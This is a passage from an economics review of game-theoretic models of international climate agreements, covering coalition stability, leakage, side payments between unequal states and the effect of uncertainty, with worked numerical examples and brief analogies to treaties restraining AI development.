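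They also proved that large agreements can be stable when benefits level off. But under the cost curve they constructed for the proof, countries acting alone cut almost as much as the members of an agreement one country smaller. The proof shows that a large agreement can form, but not that it would achieve much.

### Coal, gas and solar

A marginal cost curve can jump and then flatten when a country has two ways to cut emissions, one cheap but limited and the other more expensive but able to cut more. In Karp and Simon's example, a country generates all its electricity from coal. Suppose switching entirely to solar cuts its emissions by one unit at a cost of 20.4, while switching entirely to gas cuts half a unit at a cost of 0.75. The first half unit then comes from gas, at 1.5 per unit. The second half requires replacing the gas with solar, which costs another 19.65, or 39.3 per unit. Marginal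 cost therefore jumps from 1.5 to 39.3 and stays there until all the power is solar.

Without gas, this is the game in which each country cuts one unit or none, and 21 of 100 countries sign. With gas, an agreement of 40 countries is stable. If one member leaves, solar is no longer worthwhile for the other 39, so they switch to gas. The country that left gets 19.5 from their cuts, compared with 19.6 as a member.

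That margin of 0.1 disappears if solar costs 20.6 instead of 20.4, because a member of the agreement of 40 then gets only 19.4 and does better by leaving.

| Cost of solar | Stable size without gas | Largest stable size with gas | Gain captured without gas | Gain captured with gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.4 | 21 | 40 | 1,671.6 | 3,184 |
| 20.6 | 21 | 2 | 1,667.4 | 98.5 |

The invention of gas power nearly doubles the size of the agreement in the first case and almost eliminates the agreement in the second, although the cost of solar differs by only 1% between them. If solar costs 20.6 and the cost of gas falls from 0.75 to 0.55, a solar agreement of 41 countries becomes stable. Cheaper gas raises the number of countries that must take part before solar is worthwhile, so again a single exit would make the rest switch back to gas.

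### When a country has nothing left to cut, or cuts nothing

The limit of three members doesn't apply when outsiders cut nothing, which economists call a corner solution. This is why 91 countries could sign in the one-unit game with a cost ratio of 90.5, even though marginal cost there is constant up to the one-unit limit. Suppose instead that marginal cost rises in a straight line, starting at 50 and increasing by one with each unit cut. Of 100 countries, 51 sign, because a group of 50 would not find it worthwhile to cut anything. But each signatory cuts only one unit, and the total gain is 2,524.5 out of a possible 125,000, or about 2%.

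A country can also reach the opposite limit, where it has no emissions left to cut. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis excluded this case in 2006 and found that at most four countries would sign. Rubio and Ulph let emissions reach zero and found that larger agreements could be stable.

The table applies their approach to ten countries whose benefits from emitting level off and whose damage rises ever faster with total emissions. Members choose their emissions before non-members do. The damage parameter compares how fast marginal damage rises with how fast marginal benefit falls. The gain from cooperation is a percentage of the benefit the ten countries would get from unrestricted emissions if those emissions did no damage.

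| Damage parameter | Emissions cut without a treaty | Stable size | Gain from cooperation | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 40% | 3 | 169% | 25% |
| 1 | 91% | 6 | 66% | 20% |
| 10 | 99% | 10 | 8% | 100% |

In the last row, a country that left would stop emitting altogether, because the other nine would move first and emit just enough that any further emissions would harm the outsider more than they benefited it. So all ten stay, but they would have cut 99% of their emissions without an agreement. Allowing emissions to reach zero therefore produces large agreements without removing the small-coalition paradox.

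### Abatement costs that rise slowly

In most treaty models, countries choose only how much to emit or only how much to abate. *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza) separates the two choices. A country can cut production, or keep producing and capture the pollution at the smokestack. As before, members move first and marginal cost is linear.

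In their ten-country example, three countries would sign if capture were impossible. Capture makes larger agreements stable, and the agreements are larger when its cost rises more slowly. The table gives three of their cases. The last two columns follow from their formulas. The gain is in the model's units, in which world welfare without a treaty is between about 2,400 and 3,000.

| Slope of marginal abatement cost, relative to damage | Stable size | Gain from cooperation | Share captured |
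|---|---|---|---|
| 1.637 | 5 | 264 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 7 | 48 | 16% |
| Almost 0 | 10 | Almost 0 | Nearly all |

Where capture costs almost nothing, each country captures all its emissions with or without a treaty. Diamantoudi and colleagues conclude that having treaty members move first greatly weakens the incentive to free-ride only when countries would have chosen the same targets without a treaty. If members and outsiders choose at the same time, the stable agreement stays very small no matter how cheap capture becomes.

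These results agree with other recent work on the paradox. In *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, Finus, Furini and Rohrer give a full analytical proof of what Barrett had found in simulations. Their 2021 paper, *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, adds adaptation to climate change, such as building sea walls. The paradox disappears only if adaptation and emission cuts reinforce each other, so that doing more of one makes a country want more of the other. They argue that the evidence doesn't support this assumption.

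### How common are the helpful cost curves?

Karp and Simon warned that their results were not grounds for optimism, since the cost curves that support large agreements "might be difficult to design in practice". They were right that real marginal cost curves are unlikely to be convex throughout. Each technology has its own cost and limit, so a curve built from many of them looks like a staircase with flat steps. But a short flat step is not enough to hold a large agreement together.

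Suppose that the cheaper cuts are spread evenly over the range of costs, and that a new technology becomes worthwhile only when the *n*-th country joins. For every unit by which existing members cut more than outsiders, the newcomer loses (*n* − 2)/2 in matching them. It gains at most one for every unit that each member then cuts with the new technology. For the newcomer to gain from joining, the technology must therefore add cuts per member of at least (*n* − 2)/2 times the existing gap between members' and outsiders' cuts. Since a country can't cut more than it emits, this limits how much more than outsiders the existing members could already have been cutting.

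| Members | Cuts the new technology must add, as a multiple of members' earlier extra cuts | Largest possible earlier extra cuts, as a share of emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 20% |
| 20 | 9 | 10% |
| 50 | 24 | 4% |
| 100 | 49 | 2% |

An agreement among 50 countries would need a technology that is useless to a group of 49 but lets a group of 50 eliminate nearly all their emissions. Such a jump is unlikely because a national economy has hundreds of ways to cut emissions at different costs. The requirement is looser if most of the cheaper cuts cost a country only slightly more than it gains from them. It is also looser if a machine can remove carbon dioxide from the air at a constant cost, because a country could use it to remove more than it emits.

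Researchers could find out how common these curves are by measuring how much each country would cut at every carbon price, from its own benefit per tonne cut up to the price a full agreement would set. They could then compare the average cut with the cut just below each possible treaty price, as in the test above. The measured prices would have to be close together. For example, if a tonne does $200 of damage worldwide and 100 identical countries share it equally, each new member raises the treaty price by $2, so the curve would need a point at least every $2.

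Nobody appears to have made this comparison with measured curves. The closest attempt Karp and Simon mention is Barrett's in 1994, which used a cost function that earlier work had applied to greenhouse gases and found that two countries would sign. But the function's marginal cost was convex, so the formula itself ruled out a large agreement.

Two larger simulations use regional data, but their regions differ in several ways at once, so neither isolates the effect of the cost curve's shape. *Stability of Climate Coalitions in a Cartel Formation Game* divides the world into twelve regions and finds that stable agreements form only if the benefits of cutting emissions are high enough, and that they barely improve on countries acting alone. *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions* uses a model of the climate and the world economy called WITCH and finds that an agreement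 among all regions is unstable even with transfers, though transfers could stabilise some smaller ones.

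## How do countries outside the agreement react?

An outsider in the basic model cuts the same amount whatever the others do. Real governments might do less once other countries have reduced the problem, or they might copy what others do. A reaction function gives the effort a country chooses for each level of everyone else's effort.

### The slope of the reaction function

Let a unit of cuts be worth $1 + \psi Q$ to every country, where $Q$ is the world total, and let each country's cost still be $q^2/2$. An outsider cuts until its marginal cost, $q$, equals the value of a unit. If all the others cut $X$ between them, it chooses

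$$q = \frac{1 + \psi X}{1 - \psi}.$$

When other countries cut one more unit, an outside country changes its own cut by $\psi/(1-\psi)$, the slope of its reaction function. In the basic model ψ is zero, so the outsider does not respond. When the benefits of cuts level off, ψ is negative, and the outsider cuts less, which offsets part of the others' cuts. This effect, called leakage, could occur with any activity that an agreement restrains, including AI development. When ψ is positive, the outsider cuts more when the others do.

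If everyone chooses at the same time, the stability test gives these results for ten countries.

| ψ | Change in the other nine's total cuts when one country cuts one more unit | Stable size |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.47 | None |
| −0.04 | −0.26 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.005 | +0.05 | 3 |
| 0.0098 | +0.10 | 3 or 10 |

With a downward slope, a newcomer gets less for joining, because outsiders cut less when the enlarged coalition cuts more. A gentle upward slope isn't enough to attract a fourth member, but a slightly steeper one makes the full agreement stable as well. In the last row, ten members cut a total of 5,000 units and get 2,500 each. If one left, the countries would all cut less in response to each other's smaller cuts, the total would fall to about 418 units, and the country that left would get only 1,259.

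With ten countries, the full agreement is stable only if ψ is at least 0.0095. At 0.01, the model breaks down because ten cooperating countries would want to cut without limit. With 100 countries, the model breaks down at 0.0001, and the full agreement is stable only if ψ is no more than 0.04% below that value.

### How leakage works

Leakage in climate policy has three main channels. When members burn less coal and oil, the world price falls and outsiders burn more. When members tax carbon, steel and cement production can move to countries that don't. And when members' cuts reduce the damage from one more tonne of emissions, outside governments have less reason to restrain their own. The table above captures only the last channel.

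Most estimates come from models of the world economy that raise the carbon price in some countries and compute the change in emissions elsewhere. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, pooled 25 such studies. In these studies, outsiders typically undid 5% to 25% of members' cuts, with an average of 14%. In the ten-country example, a reaction of 14% would lower the stable size from three to two.

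Studies of actual trade and emissions give mixed results. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) used a statistical model of trade between pairs of countries and found that Kyoto commitments raised the carbon embodied in a committed country's imports from uncommitted ones by about 8%. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) looked at where multinationals reported their emissions and found no sign that the European carbon market had shifted emissions abroad. Carbon prices were low for much of the period they studied, so the result is weak evidence of how firms would respond to a much higher price.

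These figures are a poor guide to ψ. Finus and colleagues point out that the simulations usually change policy in one place and hold other governments' policies fixed. The simulations therefore measure how foreign firms and consumers respond, but the stability test also depends on what foreign governments decide.

### Buying up foreign fuel

In *Buy Coal!*, Harstad (2012) proposed that members stop leakage by buying fossil fuel deposits abroad and leaving them in the ground. In a simple example of why this could work, the world consists of members and outsiders. At a price of *p*, each group burns 60 − *p* units of fuel and extracts *p* units, starting with its cheapest deposits. The market settles at a price of 30, where each group extracts and burns 30 units.

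Suppose the members now extract only 20. The price rises to 33.3 and outsiders extract 3.3 more, which offsets a third of the members' cut. If the members first buy the outsiders' deposits that cost between 30 and 35 a unit to extract, the price can rise to 35 without bringing any new foreign supply to market, so world consumption falls by the full 10 units. Both groups then burn 25, although the outsiders have no climate policy.

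At the original price these deposits are worth nothing, because extracting them would bring no profit. Owners who foresaw a price of 35 would ask for the profit they were giving up, 12.5 in total. In Harstad's model, where only the coalition cares about emissions, the scheme achieves the outcome that is best for all countries together.

The members still have to pay for the deposits, and each would prefer that another member paid. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries contributed about $3.6 billion. It dropped the offer in 2013 after receiving about $13 million. A seller could also take the money and later reopen the field, and the members would have no court to enforce the deal.

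### When members move first

The calculations for ten countries assume that members and outsiders choose at the same time. Barrett let the members choose first, knowing how outsiders would react. When the reaction function slopes downward, members can cut less and leave outsiders to make up part of the difference.

In the earlier example, the ten countries' damage rises at an increasing rate as total emissions grow, and the damage parameter is 1 (or ψ = −1). Six countries sign if members choose first, but no agreement is stable if all countries choose at once.

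The four outsiders would undo 80% of any extra cut by the six members, so members gain only a fifth as much from each extra unit they cut as they would if outsiders didn't react. Members cut 98% of their emissions and outsiders cut 82%. The treaty raises worldwide cuts from 90.9% to 91.8%, while full cooperation would achieve 99%.

In an agreement of five, members would cut 82% and outsiders 98%, and total world cuts would fall to 90.2%, below what countries achieve with no agreement. Finus and colleagues prove more generally that when reaction functions slope downward, leading makes any given group of members better off and outsiders worse off, and lowers total cuts. Leading therefore never makes the stable agreement smaller, and often makes it larger.

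The members have to be able to commit to their emissions in advance. Once the outsiders had cut 98% of their emissions, the five members would gain as a group by cutting all of theirs. If the outsiders expected this, they would not cut so much. A treaty that any government can leave or amend is a doubtful way to make that commitment.

### The limit of four

Barrett found stable agreements ranging from two countries to all of them. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2006) solves the leadership model analytically and finds that stable agreements have at most four members. It also shows that when there are more than four countries, exactly one agreement is stable, and its members' welfare is almost at its lowest.

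The results differ because Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis required every country's emissions to stay positive, and Barrett did not. With 100 countries and a damage parameter of 1, the case in which 51 sign, a coalition of 75 would have to cut 119% of its members' emissions. Emissions stay positive for every possible coalition only if the damage parameter is at most

$$\frac{4}{N(N-4)},$$

which is 0.067 for ten countries and about 0.0004 for 100. At such low values, outsiders react weakly when there are many countries. In a world of 100, the other 99 together undo at most 4% of one country's extra cut, which leaves the members little to exploit by moving first.

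The requirement makes sense for a pollutant that disappears each year, since nobody can abate more than is emitted, but it makes less sense for carbon dioxide, which stays in the air and can in principle be removed later.

Cheap abatement makes outsiders react more strongly, which Diamantoudi and colleagues identify as the source of the leaders' advantage. But it also means a treaty adds little, as in their ten-country example.

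Trade can make stable agreements considerably larger, with more than four members even when emissions stay positive. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (Eichner and Pethig, 2013) adds a world fuel market to the leadership model. Outsiders still undo some but not all of the members' cuts. However, total emissions are only slightly lower than with no agreement, regardless of how many countries join. Eichner and Pethig caution that these results come from specific formulas and numerical examples, so they may not carry over to real negotiations.

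### Outsiders who follow

Spending on adaptation, such as sea walls, can make a country's reaction function slope upward instead of downward, so that the country cuts its own emissions more when others cut theirs. Others' cuts reduce the threat the country faces, which makes its own cuts less valuable. But the country also builds lower sea walls in response, and with lower walls each further cut in emissions protects it more. The slope is upward if this second effect is stronger. Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2018), in *Climate agreements in a mitigation-adaptation game*, showed that larger agreements can then be stable.

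Large agreements form only if countries respond very strongly to one another's efforts by doing more themselves. In a 2016 working paper, Bayramoglu and colleagues simulated 2,620 parameter combinations for ten countries that all responded in this direction (their reaction functions sloped upward). Three countries signed in 2,616 of the combinations, and all ten signed in the other four.

Finus and colleagues added that the full agreement achieves little even when it is stable, because in their formulas the slope turns upward only when adaptation is an effective substitute for cuts, and countries that can protect themselves this well have less to gain from a treaty. With 100 countries, the gain from full cooperation is then less than about 0.04% of each country's welfare without a treaty. Having members move first doesn't help either. Both groups cut more, but outsiders gain more from this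 than members do, and the full agreement needs an even steeper slope to be stable.

In *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther (2011) consider games in which acting becomes more attractive as more countries act. As with tariffs on outsiders, low and full participation can then both be stable. A small group of countries, which they call a tipping set, may be able to move everyone from low to full participation. They argue that climate negotiations may be a game of this kind.

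Suppose that each of ten countries will cut emissions in its own interest once enough others do. Three of them need two others to act, and the remaining seven need three, four, and so on up to nine others, respectively. If nobody acts, no country wants to start. But if the first three sign a treaty to cut emissions, the country that needs three others starts cutting too, then the one that needs four, until all ten are cutting. No country then wants to stop, so a treaty with only three members is enough to get all ten to cut.

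If the country that needed four others needed five instead, the chain would stop after the fourth country and the other six would do nothing. Choosing a tipping set therefore requires some knowledge of what each of the other countries would do, but governments have reason to exaggerate how many others they need.

It is also unclear why cutting emissions would become more attractive as other countries cut theirs, since marginal damage falls and weakens the incentive. The most plausible reason is that clean technology becomes cheaper, though border tariffs on countries that stay out could have the same effect. Tipping is therefore more likely for particular technologies than for emissions as a whole.

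### Finding out how outsiders react

Finus and colleagues looked for estimates of how governments' emission cuts respond to one another and found none. Several studies do find that neighbouring countries or regions tend to tighten environmental standards together, as if following one another. The studies attribute this mainly to political pressure, trade and the spread of technology, and leave adaptation out. Countries may also move together because solar panels became cheaper for all of them.

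Better evidence would come from a change in one group's climate policy that was unrelated to outsiders' actions, such as one caused by a court ruling or an unexpected election result. Researchers could then track fuel prices, trade in steel and cement, and outside governments' policies separately. If outsiders' emissions rose while their policies stayed the same, this would point to lower fuel prices or industry relocating. If outside governments loosened their carbon prices or standards, this would point to falling marginal damage. If they tightened them, this would point to governments following the group's lead.

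To test the adaptation models, researchers would also need to know whether countries that spend less on flood defences because others have cut emissions then reduce their own emissions more. Finus and colleagues found only one study claiming that adaptation and emission cuts reinforce each other. It examined flood prevention along the Brahmaputra and the Ganges.

Even good data might not show how large a stable agreement could be. In the 100-country version of the first example, the full agreement is stable if one extra unit from one country leads the other 99 to add a total of about 0.01 units. If they don't react, only three countries sign. A statistical study is unlikely to distinguish a reaction that small from none. Tipping should be easier to detect, because countries outside any treaty would start cutting soon after a few others did, and would continue even if the treaty that prompted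 them lapsed.

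## Do unequal states and side payments make agreements larger?

Most of the calculations so far treat countries as identical. Real countries differ in how much they value a public good and what it costs them to supply it, which gives some of them a reason to pay others to join or contribute. These transfers, called side payments, can be money or technology.

### Two large states and eight small ones

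Suppose ten states can each supply one unit of a public good at a cost of 1.2. Two large states value every unit at 0.7, whoever supplies it, and eight small states value it at 0.1. Each unit is worth 2.2 to the ten states combined, which is 1 more than it costs, so full cooperation yields a net gain of 10. But no state supplies a unit alone, since even a large one would pay 1.2 to get 0.7.

The two large states can form an agreement. Together they value a unit at 1.4, so each supplies one and gets 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2. If either left, the other would stop and both would get nothing, so neither leaves. A small state outside the pair gets 0.2 without supplying a unit. If it joined, it would supply a third unit and get 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9, a joiner's gain of −1.1, so it stays out.

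If the same total benefit of 2.2 were spread equally, each of the ten states would value a unit at 0.22. Five states together would value it at 1.1, less than it costs, so an agreement would need six members. They would supply six units and secure 6 of the possible 10, while the unequal pair secures only 2. Inequality alone therefore makes the agreement smaller and less productive, although two governments can reach a deal more easily than six.

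### Paying the small states

A small state must be paid 1.1 to supply a unit, because the unit costs it 1.2 and brings it 0.1. Each unit is worth 1.4 to the two large states together, so they gain 0.3 from each one they buy. If they buy all eight, all ten states supply and together get the full gain of 10. Each large state pays 4.4 and ends up with 1.4 instead of 0.2, and each small state gets 0.9.

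Ten equal states couldn't do the same. Six of them could buy the other four's units for 0.98 each, leaving each buyer with about 0.35. But if one of the six left, the remaining five would still together value a unit at 1.1 and keep buying, and the state that left would get 0.88. In the unequal world, the purchases stop if either large state leaves, because the other values a unit at only 0.7 and won't pay 1.1 for it.

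That deterrent works only as long as the small states remain sellers. If they become full members who also count one another's benefits, the nine states left after a large state leaves together value a unit at 1.5, so they keep supplying. The departing state would then get 6.3 instead of 1.4. For all ten to supply, either the two large states must commit to stay or the small ones must commit to stop supplying if either leaves.

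Buyers and sellers also have to trust each other. A small state paid in advance can keep the 1.1 and supply nothing, and a pair that pays afterwards can take the unit and refuse to pay. Kerr, Lippert and Lou (2019), in *Financial Transfers*, modelled this problem as a repeated climate game where countries also invest in technology. When countries can't commit to payments in advance, paying after a recipient has invested but before it has cut emissions sustains cooperation in the widest range of cases. Where paying for results works, it requires the smallest payments.

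### Members who commit themselves

Carraro and Siniscalco studied transfers paid out of a coalition's own gains. These could bring in every country, but only with some form of commitment. The example of 100 identical countries with cost $q^2/2$ shows why. A fourth country that joins the stable coalition of three gets 104, compared with 105.5 outside, so it needs a payment of 1.5. The three existing members each gain 2.5 from its joining, which is more than enough to cover this. But after splitting the payment, each of them has 103.5 and could get 105.5 by leaving.

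If the three countries were bound to stay, they would do best by recruiting two more. An agreement of five captures only about 0.4% of the gain from cooperation, because each recruit must receive what it would get by free-riding on the rest, and that amount grows quickly with membership. At least 61 of the 100 countries would have to commit themselves before they could pay all the others to join.

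Money could also come from outside the coalition. Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus (2005), in *Optimal Transfers and Participation Decisions in International Environmental Agreements*, proposed payments funded by both members and outsiders. In the example, an agreement among four countries needs payments totaling only 6 to keep its members from leaving, while the 96 countries outside together gain 576 when the fourth country joins. But each outsider would prefer that another country pay.

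An earlier version of Carraro and Siniscalco's paper also found that large stable coalitions exist when each country's pollution has little effect on the others, or when pollution from abroad hardly changes the harm a country's own pollution does. In the first case, a treaty brings smaller gains.

### Cooperation for sale

Barrett's 2001 article *International Cooperation for Sale* divided countries into two types by how much they value the environment. According to Yoko Sakamoto's summary, Barrett showed that strong differences between the types can reduce free-riding and that side payments among members can enlarge the agreement. Fujita objected in *A comment on "International Cooperation for Sale"* (2006) that Barrett's solution requires a condition that usually doesn't hold, and that the model's set-up needs rethinking.

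The ten-state example is similarly sensitive. Whether payments can keep all ten in the agreement depends on whether the other nine would carry on without one large state. If the small states valued a unit at 0.05 instead of 0.1, those nine would value it at only 1.1 and would stop. Both large states would then be indispensable, and payments could keep all ten in. So the full agreement is easier to hold together when the small states care less about the good, although its gain falls from 10 to 6.

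### Does the agreement earn enough to keep its members?

Johan Eyckmans and Finus in 2004, McGinty in 2007 and Hans-Peter Weikard in 2009 found a general way to design the payments. They asked whether the agreement earns enough to persuade every member to stay, rather than whether each member already wants to. The surplus is the members' total payoff minus the total of what each would get if it alone left and the others carried on. If the surplus is zero or more, the agreement is potentially internally stable, because each member can receive its payoff from leaving plus a share of the surplus, and so gains nothing by leaving. If the surplus is negative, no division of the members' earnings will keep them all.

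The table applies this test to the ten states, with small states valuing a unit at 0.1.

| Members | Members' total payoff | Sum of their payoffs from leaving | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Two large, one small | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Two large, four small | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Two large, five small | 4.9 | 11.4 | −6.5 |
| All ten | 10.0 | 19.8 | −9.8 |

Payments can support an agreement of up to six states. If a fifth small state joined, the other members would find it barely worthwhile to continue without one of the large states, so a large state that left would get 4.2. The six members secure 6 of the possible 10, which is three times what the pair secures without payments and the same as six members secure when all states are equal.

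Among identical countries, the test gives the same result as the ordinary internal stability test, because every member has the same payoff and the same incentive to leave. Paying one member to stay makes another more likely to leave, so payments among members help only when countries differ.

The scheme resembles the transfers of Chander and Tulkens, except that it assumes the remaining members keep cooperating after one country leaves. Eyckmans and Finus showed that the way members divide the surplus doesn't affect which agreements are stable. But the scheme requires an estimate of what each country would get outside the agreement, which gives governments a reason to exaggerate how well they would do there.

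### Differences without payments

Economists long assumed that without payments, differences between countries make stable agreements smaller. Members choose the cuts that are best for the group, so some get less than their share of the gains and leave. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, studied two types of country that differ either in the cost of cutting emissions or in the damage they suffer. Glanemann (2012), in *Can international environmental cooperation be bought*, summarised their finding that without payments, at most three countries cooperate, all of the same type.

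Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013) found an exception in which more than three countries can cooperate without side payments, given the right differences between two types of country. But these large coalitions achieve little, and Pavlova and de Zeeuw argued that smaller ones may be preferable.

Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, allowed every country to differ from every other. Let $\alpha_i$ be country *i*'s share of the world's benefit from a unit of cuts, and let $\beta_i$ measure how steeply its marginal cost rises, so that cutting *q* units costs it $\beta_i q^2/2$. Without payments, the country stays if

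$$\alpha_i^2\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{\beta_j}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\beta_i}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_j\Big)^2,$$

where the sums run over the other members. The left side is what it loses when they stop counting its benefit and cut less. The right side is what it saves by cutting only as much as suits it alone. With identical countries, this gives the familiar limit of three.

A country is likely to stay if its benefit share is large, since it then loses more when the others cut less and gains less by ignoring their interests. A country whose marginal cost rises slowly is harder to keep, because the group expects it to make large cuts. Finus and McGinty therefore found that large agreements are possible only when the countries that can cut most cheaply also benefit most. If the countries that benefit most instead have the fastest-rising marginal costs, fewer than three countries sign.

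In one example, all ten countries cooperate without side payments. Two countries receive 43% and 41% of the benefit, and the other eight receive 2% each. Marginal costs rise more than 1,100 times as fast in the eight small countries as in the two large ones. Full cooperation raises total cuts to 2.38 times, and world welfare to 1.51 times, their levels when countries act alone. The gain is 80 times as large as in a world of ten equal countries with the same average cost parameter.

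The example is weaker evidence against the small-coalition paradox than it seems from these figures. The gain is large mainly because two countries can cut emissions for about a thousandth of what it costs countries in the equal world. Relative to what countries achieve alone, cooperation adds much less here than among ten equal countries, where it would multiply welfare by more than five. The eight small countries make only about 0.3% of the cuts, and an agreement between the two large ones alone would secure more than 90% of the gain.

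The small countries join because they give up little and the two large ones then cut more on their behalf. The last of them to join gives up about 3.8 in the model's units and gains about 7.7 from the others' extra cuts. Small states may thus sign a treaty whose effect depends almost entirely on two members, so the number of signatories would be a poor measure of cooperation.

### Differences with payments

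Finus and McGinty's case is stronger when countries can pay one another. If one country receives 65% of the world's benefit from cuts and another receives 30%, payments can hold every country in the agreement, whatever their costs and however many others there are. For example, payments can hold all ten countries in an agreement when each has a cost of $q^2/2$ for $q$ units of cuts, each unit is worth 1 to the world, and the other eight countries split the last 5% of the benefit equally.

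| Country | Payoff if all ten cooperate, before payments | Payoff from leaving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 6.00 | 2.26 | 3.74 |
| Second | 2.50 | 1.94 | 0.57 |
| Each of the other eight | −0.44 | 0.06 | −0.49 |

The eight small countries need 3.95 in total, and the two large ones can afford up to 4.31. World welfare is 5, compared with 0.74 without a treaty. Unlike in the example without payments, the gain is large by any measure, and the small countries make most of the cuts. But the largest country has to hand over at least 56% of its pre-transfer payoff, and voters would notice the cost of those transfers more easily than the benefit.

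When all countries have the same costs, an agreement passes the test if its members' benefits are concentrated enough. Take each member's share of the members' total benefit, square it and add up the squares. For an agreement of *n* countries, the sum must be at least

$$\frac{n-2}{2n-3},$$

which is 0.47 for ten countries and approaches 0.5 as *n* grows. In the example it is 0.51. If the largest country's share fell from 65% to 60% and the eight small ones picked up the difference, the sum would be 0.45 and the full agreement would fail. The most productive stable agreement would then leave out the second country, which would free-ride, but it would still capture about 85% of the gain.

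Surprisingly, differences in benefits help stability while differences in costs do not. If countries benefit equally from each unit cut, then acting alone they cut until their marginal costs are equal, so shifting cuts between them saves nothing. If their benefits differ, those with low benefits stop while further cuts are still cheap, and the others would gladly pay for those cuts. Only members share in the savings, which gives countries a reason to join. Differences in costs can still increase the total gain.

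Finus and McGinty thought climate change fits the favourable case, because most industrial countries face steep costs for cutting emissions and care a lot about them, while most developing countries can cut them cheaply and care less. They concluded that negotiators should pay more attention to compensation. Sælen reached a similar conclusion in *Side-payments*, using simulations with real emissions, incomes and populations in which one or two large emitters could start a climate club by paying others to join. In the regional model WITCH, however, the full agreement was unstable even with transfers. Finus and McGinty's claim also became slightly more cautious, as the subtitle changed from "Diversity Pays!" in 2015 to "Diversity may pay!" in the version published in 2019.

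### If only two or three states can act

If only a few states can supply the good, the others can contribute only money, and the agreement depends on whether those few cooperate. An agreement to restrain frontier AI might be like this if only two or three states could build the most capable systems. If there are two such states and each values a unit at 0.7, both supply the good, as in the first example.

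Adding a third capable state can make full cooperation harder to sustain. If it also values a unit at 0.7, any two of the three will supply without the third. The remaining state gets 1.4 by staying out and 0.9 by joining, so it stays out. If each of the three values a unit at 0.5, no two will supply alone, and all three supply. Full cooperation among three equal states is therefore stable only when no two would supply without the third.

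Whether a good is supplied can depend as much on who benefits as on who is able to act. If two capable states value a unit at 0.5 each, or 1.0 together, they won't supply it at a cost of 1.2, although the world as a whole might gain. The states that can't supply it could pay them the remaining 0.2 per unit, but would face their own free-rider problem over who should pay.

Side payments can support large agreements when many states can act but only two or three receive all the benefit. With ten countries and the cost $q^2/2$, two equal beneficiaries can pay the other eight to join a stable agreement of all ten. Three equal beneficiaries cannot hold all ten together, because each would do better by leaving the other two to pay. Two of them could still pay the seven countries that gain nothing to join while the third stayed out, and that agreement of nine would capture about 83% of the gain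 from full cooperation.

To tell which of these cases a real problem fits, researchers would need to know each state's benefit from a unit of the good and its cost of supplying each successive unit. They could then calculate the surplus for every possible agreement and check whether costs rise slowest or fastest for the states that benefit most. A treaty may work without side payments if the states with the most to gain can also act cheaply, but it would depend on payments if those are the states whose costs rise fastest.

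Estimates of benefits would need to reflect what governments would pay. A government may value its citizens' losses at less than an economist would, or count a loss of military advantage against an agreement. The most direct evidence would be a record of past offers that showed how much states with a large stake paid others to act and whether they kept paying when another donor withdrew.

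## Does uncertainty help countries agree?

In March 2001 President George W. Bush told senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, citing "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, quote his letter as an example of uncertainty keeping a country out of a treaty. Nearly all the models so far assume that each country knows how much it will benefit from a unit of cuts. Economists who added uncertainty to such models often found that it helps countries cooperate.

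### What countries don't know, and when they find out

Countries may not know how much a unit of emission cuts is worth to all of them together. They may know the total but not how it will be shared between them. Or they may know that cutting too little will cause a catastrophe, but not how much they must cut to avoid it. Climate change involves all three kinds of uncertainty, and each affects a treaty differently.

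When countries learn the truth also matters. They may learn it before deciding whether to join, after joining but before choosing their cuts, or only when it is too late to change anything. Kyoto was an example of the second case. Countries adopted it in 1997 for cuts due in 2008–2012, and the UN's panel of climate scientists published new findings in the meantime.

### When the size of the benefit is uncertain

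*Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) studies uncertainty about a benefit that is the same for every country, using the game where each country cuts one unit or none. Suppose there are ten countries, cutting a unit costs 1, and each unit cut gives every country a benefit of either 0.52 or 0.17, with equal probability.

If the countries never learn whether each unit is worth 0.52 or 0.17 to each of them, they act on the average, 0.345. Three members together value a unit at 1.035, just over its cost of 1, so three join. Each unit is worth 3.45 to all ten countries, so the three add an expected 7.35 to total welfare. If the countries learn the benefit before joining, two join when it is 0.52 and add 8.4, while six join when it is 0.17 and add 4.2. The average is 6.3, which is less than the 7.35 expected without learning.

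| When countries learn the benefit | Members | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 7.35 |
| Before joining | 2 or 6 | 6.3 |
| Between joining and acting | 2 | 4.2 |

When countries learn the benefit of cuts before deciding whether to join, average membership rises from three to four, but welfare falls because the large group forms when cuts are worth little and the small one forms when they are worth a lot. A single decision-maker can never lose by learning more, since it can ignore what it learns, but a country in a treaty can't ignore it because the other members know it too. A third member is indispensable while nobody knows the benefit. Once everyone knows it is 0.52, that member can see that the other two would carry on without it, so it leaves.

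Learning between joining and acting is worse still. Two countries join, and they cut only if the benefit turns out to be 0.52. An agreement of six would cut in either case and add 14.7, but it isn't stable. A member that left would gain 0.48 if the benefit was high, because the other five would keep cutting, and would lose only 0.02 if it was low, because they would stop. All six would stay only if the low benefit had a probability of at least 96%. Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion*, drew parameters at random and found that the low benefit was likely enough to keep the larger agreement stable in only about 4% of cases.

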